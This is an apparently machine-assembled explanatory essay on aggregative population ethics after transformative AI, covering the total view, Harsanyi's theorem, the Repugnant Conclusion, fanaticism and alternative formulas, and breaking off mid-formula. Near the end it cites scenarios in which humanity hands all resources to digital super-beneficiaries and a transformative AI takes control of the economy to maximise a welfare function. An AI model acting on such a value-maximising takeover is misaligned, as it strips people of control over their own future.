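# Whether adding up welfare can guide the long-run future after transformative AI

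## What an aggregative value theory is and why AI makes the choice practical

An aggregative value theory ranks outcomes by combining the value of their parts, such as lives or experiences, into one overall value. The simplest is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another exactly when its total welfare is greater. Welfare is how well a life or experience goes for the one who has it. Such theories date back at least to Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism of 1789. Advanced AI gives them a new use because it could let a civilisation act on such a ranking across enormous numbers of minds for a very long time.

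Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares two futures of equal size. In the first, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two of them are alike in body, character, interests or accomplishments. The best of these lives are only modestly better than the worst. In the second, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first, with the same psychology and life history. On the total view, the second future is better. If the first contains a million lives that average 95 units of welfare, and the best life reaches 100, then the first future totals 95 million units and the second 100 million. But to MacAskill, a future that repeats one kind of life as often as physics allows seems impoverished. Whether aggregative theories should guide the long-run future depends in large part on whether to trust the sum or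 this intuition.

### Value functions and welfare

A value function gives each possible future a number, with higher numbers for better futures. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only people. In one future, Ann has welfare 6 and Ben has 4. In another, Ann has 9 and Ben has 2. A function that adds their welfare gives 10 and 11, so it ranks the second future higher. A function that uses only the welfare of whoever is worse off gives 4 and 2, so it ranks the first future higher.

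The total view is the function that adds. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the procedure: represent how good each person's life is by a number, positive for good lives, negative for bad ones and zero for lives that are neither, then sum. For *n* people with welfare w₁ to wₙ,

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

Since *n* can vary, creating someone with a good life counts as an improvement, just as helping an existing person does. Ann alone at 8 is worse than Ann at 6 with Ben at 4, even though Ann is worse off in the second case. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology* (2017), points out that the total view is well defined only once someone has chosen a zero point, usually the threshold at which a life becomes worth living. Raising the zero by three units reverses the ranking of the two outcomes, because Ann alone then scores 5, while the pair score 3 and 1, for a total of 4.

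Not every aggregative theory adds, and some philosophers reject aggregation altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* contrasts aggregation with ranking whole worlds directly, an approach inspired by G. E. Moore's work on "organic unities". For example, a world with a crime and its punishment may seem better than a world with the crime alone, even though the punishment adds pain, and this judgment need not come from summing separate values. Others object to adding welfare across people. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the usual example. The total view implies that preventing enough mild headaches outweighs saving a life, while opponents believe no number of headaches would be enough.

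Philosophers also disagree about what the welfare numbers measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the standard division into hedonism (welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain), desire theories (welfare is getting what one wants) and objective list theories (welfare includes goods such as knowledge and friendship, whose value does not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire). Two well-known cases, John Rawls's grass-counter and Robert Nozick's experience machine, show how these theories differ. Ann, a brilliant mathematician, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and she does so, alone and with little pleasure. Ben wanted to write a great novel, but he spends his life in a machine that gives him the blissful, false experience of having written one. A hedonist would say that Ben's life goes better, a desire theorist would say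 that Ann's does, and an objective list theorist may well think both lives go badly.

The dispute rarely matters much in ordinary life. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) notes that money, education and health tend to help people on any of the three accounts. But that agreement depends on present conditions. A civilisation able to design minds could make beings who live in bliss without knowledge or friends, or beings who have every preference satisfied but feel very little.

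### Pareto, Anonymity and separability

Much of the argument about variety depends on three principles. One is Pareto, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. For example, an outcome with Ann at welfare level 6 and Ben at 5 is better than one with both at 5. Hardly anyone objects to that in a two-person case.

Anonymity is the principle that two outcomes with the same number of lives at each welfare level are equally good. If Ann has welfare 7 and Ben has 3, swapping their levels leaves the outcome equally good, which is a natural way to express impartiality. But the principle also applies when the contents of the lives change. An outcome with a violinist and a farmer, each at welfare 7, is exactly as good as one with two identical violinists at 7. MacAskill shows that anyone who accepts both Pareto and Anonymity must rank the future of copies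 above the future of varied lives, so this ranking does not depend on adding up welfare.

Separability is the principle that people who are unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Suppose Ben lived in ancient Egypt, and someone today could create Ann with welfare 5. On the total view, her life adds 5 whatever Ben's was like. On the average view, counting only these two people, creating her makes things better if Ben's welfare was 2, because the average rises to 3.5, but worse if it was 8, because the average falls to 6.5. It seems odd that welfare in ancient Egypt should affect whom to create now, and philosophers often object to theories that violate separability for this reason. The underlying question is whether a world's value is just the sum of what each individual contributes, which the philosophers Tarsney and Thomas treat as a central dividing line in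 the study of better and worse outcomes. Anyone who values variety for its own sake holds a non-additive view, because how much a life adds to variety depends on which other lives exist.

### Measuring value by gambles

To call one future half as good as another is to claim more than that it is worse, and the claim needs a scale. Counting lives or planets will not provide a neutral one, since theories disagree about what each is worth. Forethought's essay on eutopia uses gambles instead. Give extinction the value 0. Give the value 1 to a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A future then has value ½ if it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best feasible future and extinction. In general a future has value *p* when it is as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, because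 the expected value of that gamble is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

The method works for any view whose ranking of gambles meets the four conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory. First, the view must compare every pair of gambles. Second, if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. Third, if B ranks between A and C, some mix of A and C must be exactly as good as B. Fourth, mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, at the same odds, must not change their order. These conditions determine a value function except for its zero and its unit. The method sets the zero at extinction and uses the best feasible future to set the unit. The conditions exclude some serious positions, such as the view that certain futures are incomparable, which fails the first condition and so has no such value function.

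A mostly-great future is one with at least half the value of the best feasible one. The threshold itself has no special significance, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. The scale puts human extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Using it commits someone to more than everyday talk of "half as good" does, because the scores also determine which gambles to prefer. Someone who would take a guaranteed pleasant future over a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction values the pleasant future above ½, however dull it seems by comparison. A theorist who values the same future at 0.1 must prefer the coin toss to it, and must even prefer an 11 per cent chance of the best future with an 89 per cent chance of extinction. Low scores for pleasant futures are therefore harder to believe than they first sound, and anyone who assigns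 them should be ready to defend that gamble.

The total view only ranks outcomes, so it can't settle these gambles without a rule for risk. The usual rule is to maximise expected welfare. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives an example in which a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is better by this rule than a 50 per cent chance of saving 150, because the expected numbers saved are 100 and 75. Under the same rule, if extinction counts as 0 and the best future as 1, a future with a tenth of the best future's welfare has value 0.1.

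### Ranking outcomes and deciding what to do

Someone can accept a ranking of outcomes without being obliged to bring about the best one. Greaves argues that every plausible moral theory needs some ordering of outcomes, including theories that forbid certain ways of pursuing the best one. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth, who is in hospital for routine tests, and giving them his organs. One can consistently believe that it is better if five people survive than if one does, and that the surgeon must not operate because the sixth patient has a right to life.

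The same limit applies to sums over the whole future. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, treats the value of the future as the area under a curve,

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt,

where v(t) is the value of humanity at time *t* and τ is the time at which its future ends. The curve can include art, knowledge and the natural environment as well as welfare. If morality also contains personal freedoms or unbreakable rules that have nothing to do with value, Ord says, the framework is silent about them.

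Even philosophers who think that consequences alone make acts right mostly advise against calculating them. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick distinguished what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a golfer, whose ball obeys the laws of physics although she computes no forces, and an investor, who judges stocks by total return but does best by buying an index fund. People who try to maximise welfare directly miscalculate, and they usually do better by following rules with a long record of making lives go well, such as keeping promises and telling the truth.

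So a person can accept the total view as a ranking of futures and still refuse to let any government, company or machine use it to make decisions. But the golfer's defence is weaker for the long-run future than for daily life. No one has ever populated other star systems, so inherited rules of thumb may fit that decision badly. Direct calculation is untested there too, and a mistake in the formula would carry over into every mind and institution built on it.

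### What AI adds

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The choice between varied lives and copies hardly arises before such a transition. MacAskill observes that when institutions have tried to enforce uniformity, they have tended to reduce welfare too, so people who held the total view and people who valued variety had reason to oppose the same policies.

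Digital minds, which run on computers, could separate the two. Engineers could search for the designs that yield the most welfare per unit of resources, then copy and rerun the best ones in enormous numbers. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe what this would allow, assuming that suitably built AI could be conscious. Population growth that takes humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. With enough hardware, digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people, perhaps millions. In one hypothetical case, the energy that sustains a person for a month runs ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as many months of life.

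Each account of welfare suggests a different way to produce a lot of it with few resources. If welfare is pleasure, designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures, so that intense pleasure lasts indefinitely. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, they could give a mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Goods on an objective list would take more work, but Shulman and Bostrom think friendship might be divided into loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, which engineers could recombine more efficiently. Under the total view, pursuing the most efficient source of welfare to the end leads to a monoculture, a future made almost wholly of identical copies of one kind of life or experience. For a hedonist, the copies would be hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible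 per unit of resources.

AI could also make early decisions hard to reverse. Forethought argues that if AI drives an explosive industrial expansion, settlement beyond the solar system could begin within years or decades, and the first wave would claim essentially all the resources that will ever be available. The first generation able to do so might also fix its values or institutions so firmly that later generations could not change them, an outcome known as lock-in.

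### Stability, freedom and variety

A theory that guides choices this large should support three things that people want from a long future. One is stability, which means that a good future stays good and that its inhabitants can correct errors. A society permanently committed to a mistake is not stable in this sense, even if it lasts. The two requirements can conflict, because an institution strong enough to prevent decay may also be strong enough to prevent reform.

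Freedom means that the inhabitants shape their own lives and their society. Contentment is poor evidence of freedom, because people could engineer their own preferences, and those of their offspring, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

Variety means that the future contains many kinds of life. Neither variety nor freedom guarantees the other. Forethought's essay on eutopia describes one future of happy, free clones and another of widely diverse, happy engineered drones, and suggests that both could fall far short of the ideal.

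The total view gives these three no weight of their own. Its defenders can still value them as means, if free, varied and correctable societies produce more welfare than the alternatives. That is a reasonable assumption for human beings, given how badly enforced uniformity has gone, but a much less safe one for minds designed to flourish under any conditions.

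## The case for adding up welfare and accepting the result

Anyone who accepts the total view needs a good reason for adding up welfare. The early utilitarians did not give one. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, observes that Bentham told his readers to add up an act's effects on each individual but never explained why adding was the right way to combine them. Economists later found better arguments, showing that a few seemingly modest principles about impartiality and risk rule out almost every way of combining welfare except adding it up.

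### Impartiality between persons and times

The total view counts a unit of welfare the same whoever has it and whenever they have it. Few people object to treating persons equally, but treating times equally is more contested because economists often discount future benefits. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one good life today outweighs about 20,000 equally good lives a thousand years from now.

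Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, found that such discounting has no place in a theory that ranks outcomes by lifetime welfare alone. Suppose, for example, that Ann would have welfare 10 if she lived now and 11 if she lived a thousand years from now, and that the timing affects nobody else. The Pareto principle implies that the later life is better, but almost any discount rate implies the opposite. The case is contrived for human beings, but the designers of a digital mind could store it and choose when to run it. A totalist may still discount distant benefits for the chance that they never arrive.

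### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding in 1955. It concerns a fixed, finite group of people and has three premises. One is that the overall ranking of gambles, from better to worse, meets the conditions of expected utility theory. Another is that the ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person meets the same conditions. The last is a Pareto principle for gambles: if a gamble is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. From these Harsanyi proved that overall value is a sum,

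V = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ,

where uᵢ is a utility function that represents how good gambles are for person *i*, on a suitably chosen scale.

A coin toss shows where the adding comes from. Heads gives Ann utility 10 and Ben 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Ben 10. Each of them has an expected utility of 5, so for each the toss is exactly as good as getting 5 for certain. By the Pareto principle, the toss is then exactly as good overall as an outcome in which both have 5. But expected utility theory also makes the value of the toss the average of the values of its two results:

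V(5, 5) = ½ V(10, 0) + ½ V(0, 10).

If impartiality makes the two results equally good, each must be as good as the equal outcome. Only the sum of 10 matters, regardless of how it is distributed.

An egalitarian will want to reject the Pareto principle in this argument. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber 2023) discusses a case from the economist Roger Myerson that shows why. Under one policy, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Ben both get a utility of 1 or both get 0. Under another, the toss decides which of them gets 1 and which gets 0. Each person has the same even chance under both policies, so Harsanyi's premises imply that the policies are equally good. Someone who cares about equality of results will prefer the first policy, because Ann and Ben end up equally well off however the coin lands.

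The theorem also leaves open how to compare one person's utility with another's. Doubling all of Ben's utilities does not change his ranking of gambles, but it doubles his influence on the sum. Humans have similar bodies and brains, which gives us some basis for comparing their utilities. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we may have much less basis for comparing those of digital minds. A method that gives every agent equal influence based on its preferences alone could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind.

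Amartya Sen and John Weymark instead questioned whether these utilities measure welfare. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her welfare. A guaranteed welfare of 25 is then as good for her as a coin toss between 0 and 100, because both have an expected utility of 5. If the same is true of Ben, an outcome in which each has welfare 25 has the same sum of utilities as one in which Ann has 100 and Ben has 0. Yet the second outcome contains twice as much welfare. On this reading, Harsanyi's premises permit a theory other than the total view, one that gives priority to the worse off.

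Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that there was ever a precise scale of welfare that his utilities could fail to match. She argues that before decision theory, people could say that one life was better for Ann than another, but "how much better" had no settled meaning, and that Harsanyi gave it one. Her defence works best for a theorist who has no other measure in mind. A hedonist who thinks pleasure comes in amounts that don't depend on what anyone would gamble for it still has to show that those amounts match the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem.

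Harsanyi assumed that the same people exist whatever happens, so his theorem doesn't cover how many minds to create. Gustafsson and colleagues extended it to changing populations without assuming expected utility theory. Their central principle considers only people who are certain to exist. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Ann exists, and she has welfare 1 if she does. Under policy A, Ben has 1 if Ann exists and 7 if she does not. Under policy B, he has 9 if she exists and 1 if she does not. Policy B gives Ben better prospects, an even chance of 9 or 1 instead of 7 or 1, and changes nothing for Ann. The principle therefore ranks B higher, but the average view ranks A higher because its expected average is 4, against 3 for B. Gustafsson and colleagues combine their principle with some other weak conditions to derive a family of theories, the simplest of which maximises expected total welfare.

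### What separability leaves

A second argument for adding up welfare starts from separability and doesn't rely on gambles. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) imagine humans who leave Earth, travel through space for several generations and settle a planet around a distant star. They lose all contact with Earth, and neither group can affect the other. If separability holds, the colonists can work out which of their options is best without knowing whether anyone on Earth is still alive. Without it, the right size for their next generation may depend on how many people live on Earth or how happy they are.

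Blackorby and colleagues combine separability with Pareto, Anonymity, a continuity condition that excludes sudden jumps in value, and the assumption that every population has a critical level. A population's critical level is the welfare at which adding one person would make the outcome neither better nor worse. Suppose the critical level for the colonists is *c*. The existing colonists are equally well off whether or not someone is added at *c*, so by separability their number and welfare can't affect the comparison. So *c* must be the critical level for every other population too.

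If a unit of welfare also counts the same whoever gains it, the only theories left are those with the value function

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c).

Setting *c* at zero gives the total view, and any other number gives a critical-level view. Without the condition about equal units, the theorem also allows sums of transformed welfare, which can favour the worse off. The case for zero is that a positive critical level makes it bad to create some people whose lives are worth living. Blackorby and colleagues still prefer a positive level because they find the total view's implications for large populations worse.

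They also describe a family case in which the total view gives an answer that many people reject. A parent, who will have welfare 6 either way, can devote resources to a disabled child, who will then reach 5. Or the parent can leave that child at 0 and have a second child, who will reach 6. The totals are 11 and 12, so the total view favours having the second child. Separability has the advantage that we can reach this conclusion without investigating the welfare of the ancient Greeks, but the conclusion is hard to accept.

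The theorem identifies a difficulty with valuing variety, but it does not show that variety has no value. It covers only theories that rank outcomes by lifetime welfare alone. Someone who thinks a varied world is better even when no one's welfare is higher rejects that assumption, so the proof does not apply to their view. They still need to explain why lives on a planet they can never affect should make a difference to which lives are worth creating here.

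### Value per unit of resources

A civilisation that set out to maximise total welfare would have a budget of energy and matter. The total it could reach is that budget multiplied by the welfare it gets from each unit, so it would look for whatever has the highest ratio. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman worked out what this means for a hedonist. He set hedonium beside "dolorium", computing hardware optimised to produce the most pain per unit of energy. If a civilisation spent a substantial share of a galaxy's energy on either, all human and animal life would be negligible in the sum. The hedonist could then estimate the galaxy's net value as

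(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D),

where H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D is the pain that dolorium yields per joule.

Shulman assumes by default that H equals D. People may doubt this because the worst pains they know seem stronger than the best pleasures, but evolution can explain the difference. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a fire, whereas no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much, so natural selection favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. Engineers would not face that constraint. If the assumption is right, a future would need only moderately more hedonium than dolorium to be very good. A commenter on the essay doubted that the two would vary independently, since a faction known to want hedonium gives its rivals a reason to threaten it with dolorium.

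Other theories of welfare besides hedonism also allow enormous ratios. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare, and they describe nine routes to making one. Besides needing few resources and thinking fast, a digital mind might feel bliss beyond anything a human brain can produce, or pursue ever more elaborate projects without tiring, which would add to its welfare on an objective list theory that includes achievement. Because there are so many routes, their conclusion holds even if several turn out to be impossible.

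Knutsson (2017) accepts that future beings could feel more pleasure and more pain than humans do, but doubts that anyone knows what a unit of either is. He compares the problem to asking whether a joule produces more fear or more pride, which has no clear answer without a unit of each. Calling the units "fearons" and "pridons" does not help. One proposal in the literature is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure that a subject can detect. But a device built to pass through as many detectable steps as possible might not seem to feel much joy. Knutsson adds that the largest sum of pleasure need not involve the most intense pleasure, because hardware might produce a larger total through many mild experiences.

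His objection applies more to what engineers would build than to whether digital minds could live very well. A machine that maximises pleasure per joule needs a definition of pleasure and will build whatever scores highest on it. A small error in the definition that would hardly matter in a survey of human happiness could then determine what fills a galaxy. Harsanyi's method avoids this problem for a single mind by inferring utility from its choices between gambles, but it cannot compare that mind with one of a different design, and a maximiser would have to make such comparisons constantly.

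### Many mediocre minds

Even with an agreed unit of welfare, the minds that produce it most efficiently might not be very happy. In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) considers robots that spread through space and convert planets into happy minds. If each further improvement in an experience takes more resources than the last, the robots would create more total welfare by spreading a mix of mediocre experiences over more planets, rather than raising every planet to the highest possible bliss.

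In an invented example, a mind with welfare *w* uses F + w² units of resources, where F is the fixed amount needed for the mind to exist at all and w² is the amount needed to make its life good. With 100 units available, the results are as follows.

| Fixed cost F | Welfare of each mind | Cost of each mind | Number of minds | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
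| 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5,000 | 500 |

When F is 1, fifty minds at welfare 1 beat ten minds at welfare 3. When F falls to 0.01, five thousand minds at welfare 0.1 do far better than either. In general a budget B buys B ÷ (F + w²) minds, so the total is

B × w ÷ (F + w²).

Total welfare is largest when w, the welfare of each mind, equals the square root of F. Cheaper hardware therefore makes the best future larger and each life in it worse. As F approaches zero, the welfare of each mind also approaches zero, while the total grows without limit.

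The result depends on how cost rises with welfare. Suppose instead that there is no fixed cost and that a mind with welfare *w* costs only the square root of *w*. A budget of 100 then buys a hundred minds at welfare 1 or a single mind at welfare 10,000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the largest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than cost, and from a few giant ones if it grows faster. They think it would be a coincidence if minds of human size were best. The result also depends on how much time is available. Trammell notes that over a limited period, further expansion brings diminishing returns, so the robots would do better to raise the quality of the experiences on the planets they can reach.

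No one knows how the resources needed to support a being depend on its welfare, so a totalist can't yet say whether the ideal future contains huge, ecstatic beings or tiny, barely contented ones. Either future is far from what most people hope for.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

The tiny minds in the cost example are an engineering version of an older problem. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that on the total view, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. Any population of more than 100 trillion people at welfare 0.01 has a higher total, so the total view ranks it above them.

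In the "very repugnant" conclusion, the larger population also includes terrible lives. Suppose one population has a thousand people at welfare 100, for a total of 100,000. A second has a thousand people in agony at −100 and 20.1 million people at 0.01. The lives in agony contribute −100,000 and the others contribute 201,000, so the second population totals 101,000 and counts as better.

Defenders of the total view often begin by questioning the intuition. Nobody can picture 100 trillion people, and the word "barely" suggests a life of misery, although a life at 0.01 contains slightly more good than bad. In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers published an article in the journal *Utilitas* agreeing that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Some of them think the conclusion is true, others are unsure but don't think it would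 matter much, and others doubt that it makes sense. The article shows that a number of leading researchers no longer treat the conclusion as a refutation, but it was not a survey of the field, so it can't show how many experts agree.

Another reply is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. Parfit's own Mere Addition Paradox reaches the Repugnant Conclusion through steps that each look harmless. Blackorby and colleagues prove that no theory can meet their basic conditions and ignore the welfare of unaffected people without sometimes favouring the creation of lives not worth living, or implying either the Repugnant Conclusion or the Sadistic Conclusion. The Sadistic Conclusion ranks a population with bad lives above some larger population whose lives are all worth living.

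Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson argued in 2021 that rival theories also imply repugnant results once the comparison includes existing people. Suppose, for example, that a thousand people already exist at welfare −10. Adding ten people at welfare 100 raises the average to about −8.9, while adding a million people at 0.01 raises it to 0, so the average view prefers the million drab lives. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) replies that this version is not clearly counterintuitive and that the disagreement may come down to separability. A critic of the total view can fairly say that the million lives look attractive here only because the existing people are so badly off, which is not true of Parfit's case.

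These replies make the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept as a ranking of imaginary populations. They are less comforting to someone with a budget and a cost function like the one above, who would have to choose the 5,000 minds at 0.1. The very repugnant version is harder to explain away, because agony is not difficult to imagine. A totalist can answer that a maximiser would leave out the agony if it could, since that would raise the total. But if the agony is a by-product of the cheapest process, a totalist would have to accept it whenever the gains were large enough.

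### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

A totalist who maximises expected welfare may also have to prefer a tiny chance of enormous welfare to a guaranteed good future. Suppose one policy guarantees a future with a total welfare of 10¹⁵. Another has one chance in 10²⁰ of producing 10³⁶ and otherwise produces nothing. The gamble's expected total is 10¹⁶, ten times that of the guarantee. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that, however small the probability, a large enough amount of welfare makes such a gamble better than the guarantee.

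*Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposes that self-replicating probes spread at close to the speed of light and turn lifeless matter into hedonium. The writer believes that even a slight increase in the odds of this outcome "swamps almost anything else" and says the proposal is not meant to make utilitarianism look absurd. The probes would spare solar systems that contain life, partly as a hedge in case happiness is not all that matters. One reader replied that converting almost the whole universe would be a bad idea for anyone not extraordinarily confident in their ethical views. Another said that even people who share the goal should work on human survival and spaceflight first.

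A defender of fanaticism can reply with a series of small trades, starting from a guarantee of a million good lives. It seems reasonable to exchange this for a 99 per cent chance of a billion good lives, then to accept another 1 per cent cut in the probability for a trillion, and so on. After 2,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion. Someone who prefers the original guarantee to the final gamble must either refuse one of the trades, though each resembles the one before, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

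A totalist could also adopt a more cautious rule for risk than maximising expected welfare, but doing so would give up part of the case for adding. Harsanyi assumed expected utility theory for overall value, and Gustafsson and colleagues derived it together with the rule of adding up welfare. A totalist who relies on their theorems therefore cannot easily reject fanaticism.

### Freedom, variety and stability as means

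Totalists have often been strong supporters of freedom. John Stuart Mill defended liberty on grounds of utility, arguing that adults usually know their own circumstances better than the officials who would direct them, and that a society learns when people try different ways of living. Totalists also have reason to value stability, because people can plan and cooperate when they trust others to keep to the rules.

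The philosopher R. M. Hare explained how a utilitarian can follow such rules wholeheartedly. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he distinguished two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow firm principles and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they ask which principles would do the most good if people accepted them. Hare thought human beings should mostly think at the intuitive level, because they lack information and time and easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is for the best. He contrasted them with an imaginary "archangel" who has superhuman knowledge and none of these weaknesses. The archangel needs no rules because it can work out the best act in every case.

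An advanced AI could come much closer to the archangel than any person does. If it could predict which lives would go best, Mill's argument from local knowledge would be weaker, and weaker still if the AI had designed both the minds living those lives and their preferences. Experiments in living would still help in the search for the best kind of life, but once the search had ended, a totalist would count each further experiment as a loss of welfare. A totalist would still value stability, though mainly because it protects the chosen design, and would value the ability to correct errors only if that design might be mistaken.

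Shulman and Bostrom note that, on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, humanity should hand over all its resources to them and perish if it is "no longer instrumentally useful". A totalist today has good reasons to oppose this. Nobody knows how to measure welfare across different minds, an AI may be mistaken or serve other goals, and people who fear such a transfer would fight to prevent it. These reasons all concern ignorance or conflict, and progress could weaken each of them.

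Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans receive 0.01 per cent. On the total view, this would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90 per cent as good as humans keeping everything, because total resources would be so large. The compromise is attractive for anyone unsure of their values or worried about conflict. But a totalist without these concerns would still count the human share as a loss. If all the resources could support 10³⁰ happy lives, that share could have supported 10²⁶.

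## Changing the formula: averages, thresholds and ceilings

Some philosophers and economists accept that the value of a future depends on everyone's welfare but think adding is the wrong way to combine it. They object that adding leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, ignores how welfare is distributed, or gives too much weight to tiny chances of enormous value. Each objection has led to a different formula.

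### The main alternatives

The average view divides the total by the number of people:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n.

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because a larger population is better only if its average welfare is higher. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2022) gives the example of ten billion people at welfare 1. On the average view, raising all of them to 2 is better than creating any number of new people at 1.5, since the new people can never bring the average up to 1.5. But on this view, adding a person in torment can also be better than adding people with good lives. If ten people have welfare 16, adding one person at −20 lowers the average to 12.7, while adding twenty people at 10 lowers it to 12.

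Critical-level views subtract a fixed level *c* from each person's welfare before adding. If *c* is positive, these views also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because no number of lives below *c* can outweigh a smaller population of excellent ones.

Variable-value views, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, are a compromise between the total and the average. One version is

V = average welfare × g(n),

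where g(n) rises with the size of the population but levels off towards a ceiling. Extra people matter a great deal when there are few of them and hardly at all when there are many.

The priority view gives a gain in welfare more weight the worse off the recipient is. It adds up f(w) across people, where w is a person's welfare and f is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root.

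A bounded value function has a ceiling, a floor or both, however large the population becomes. A simple example is T ÷ (T + 100), where T is total welfare. As T grows, the result approaches 1 but never reaches it. Bounded functions are attractive mainly because they limit how much a tiny chance of vast welfare can be worth.

The table gives the scores of four populations under each view, with *c* = 2, g(n) = 10n ÷ (n + 10) and f(x) = √x. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

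| View | Ten people at 16 | Five at 36, five at 1 | Forty at 12 | 600 at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 160 | 185 | 480 | 600 |
| Average | 16 | 18.5 | 12 | 1 |
| Critical-level | 140 | 165 | 400 | −600 |
| Variable-value | 80 | 92.5 | 96 | 9.8 |
| Priority | 40 | 35 | 138.6 | 600 |
| Bounded | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Only the priority view ranks the ten equal lives above the five rich and five poor ones, but, like the total view, it ranks the 600 drab lives highest. The critical-level view avoids that result, but it ranks the 600 lives (−600) below ten people in agony at −50 each (−520), even though all 600 lives are worth living.

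The bounded view ranks the populations in the same order as the total view, because its value always rises with the total. This kind of ceiling therefore does not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and changes only how gambles are ranked. A guaranteed total of 100 has value 0.5 here, and every outcome has a value below 1. The guarantee is therefore better than any gamble that offers less than a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome and otherwise nothing, however good that outcome is.

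That caution can go against everyone's interests. Suppose one policy gives each of a hundred people a welfare of 4.9, while another tosses a single coin to decide whether they all get 10 or all get 0. Each person's expected welfare is higher under the coin toss (5 rather than 4.9), but the bounded function gives the toss a value of 0.45 and the guarantee a value of 0.83. If expected welfare measures how good a gamble is for each person, the function violates the Pareto principle for gambles, which Harsanyi's theorem assumes.

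A floor brings a different problem, which Forethought's draft on variety illustrates with someone who thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering. They can adopt a policy that creates one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full of suffering. If the universe full of suffering is already close enough to the floor, the trillion lives hardly lower its value, so the policy counts as an improvement. Removing the floor brings back fanaticism about suffering, because a tiny chance of a sufficiently bad outcome could then outweigh the near-certainty of an excellent one.

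### What a maximiser would build

The formulas differ even more when used to design a future. Suppose again that a mind with welfare *w* needs F + w² units of resources, where F is 0.01, and that 100 units are available. The best population of equally happy minds that these resources can support under each formula is as follows.

| View | Number of minds | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,000 | 0.1 |
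| Average | 1 | 10 |
| Critical-level | 6 | 4.1 |
| Variable-value | 10 | 3.2 |
| Priority | 7,500 | 0.06 |
| Bounded | 5,000 | 0.1 |

The priority view spreads resources even more thinly than the total view, because the first small amount of welfare in each new mind counts for so much. The average view puts everything into one mind. A critical level stops cheaper hardware from making lives worse and worse. As F approaches zero, the best level of welfare approaches 2*c*, which is 4 here, instead of zero. But that level depends on *c*, and there is no agreed way to choose *c*.

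The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare three welfare functions that a transformative AI might maximise after taking control of the economy. The "Benthamite" function is

N₀ ∫ e^((n − ρ)t) u(C(t)) M(t) dt,

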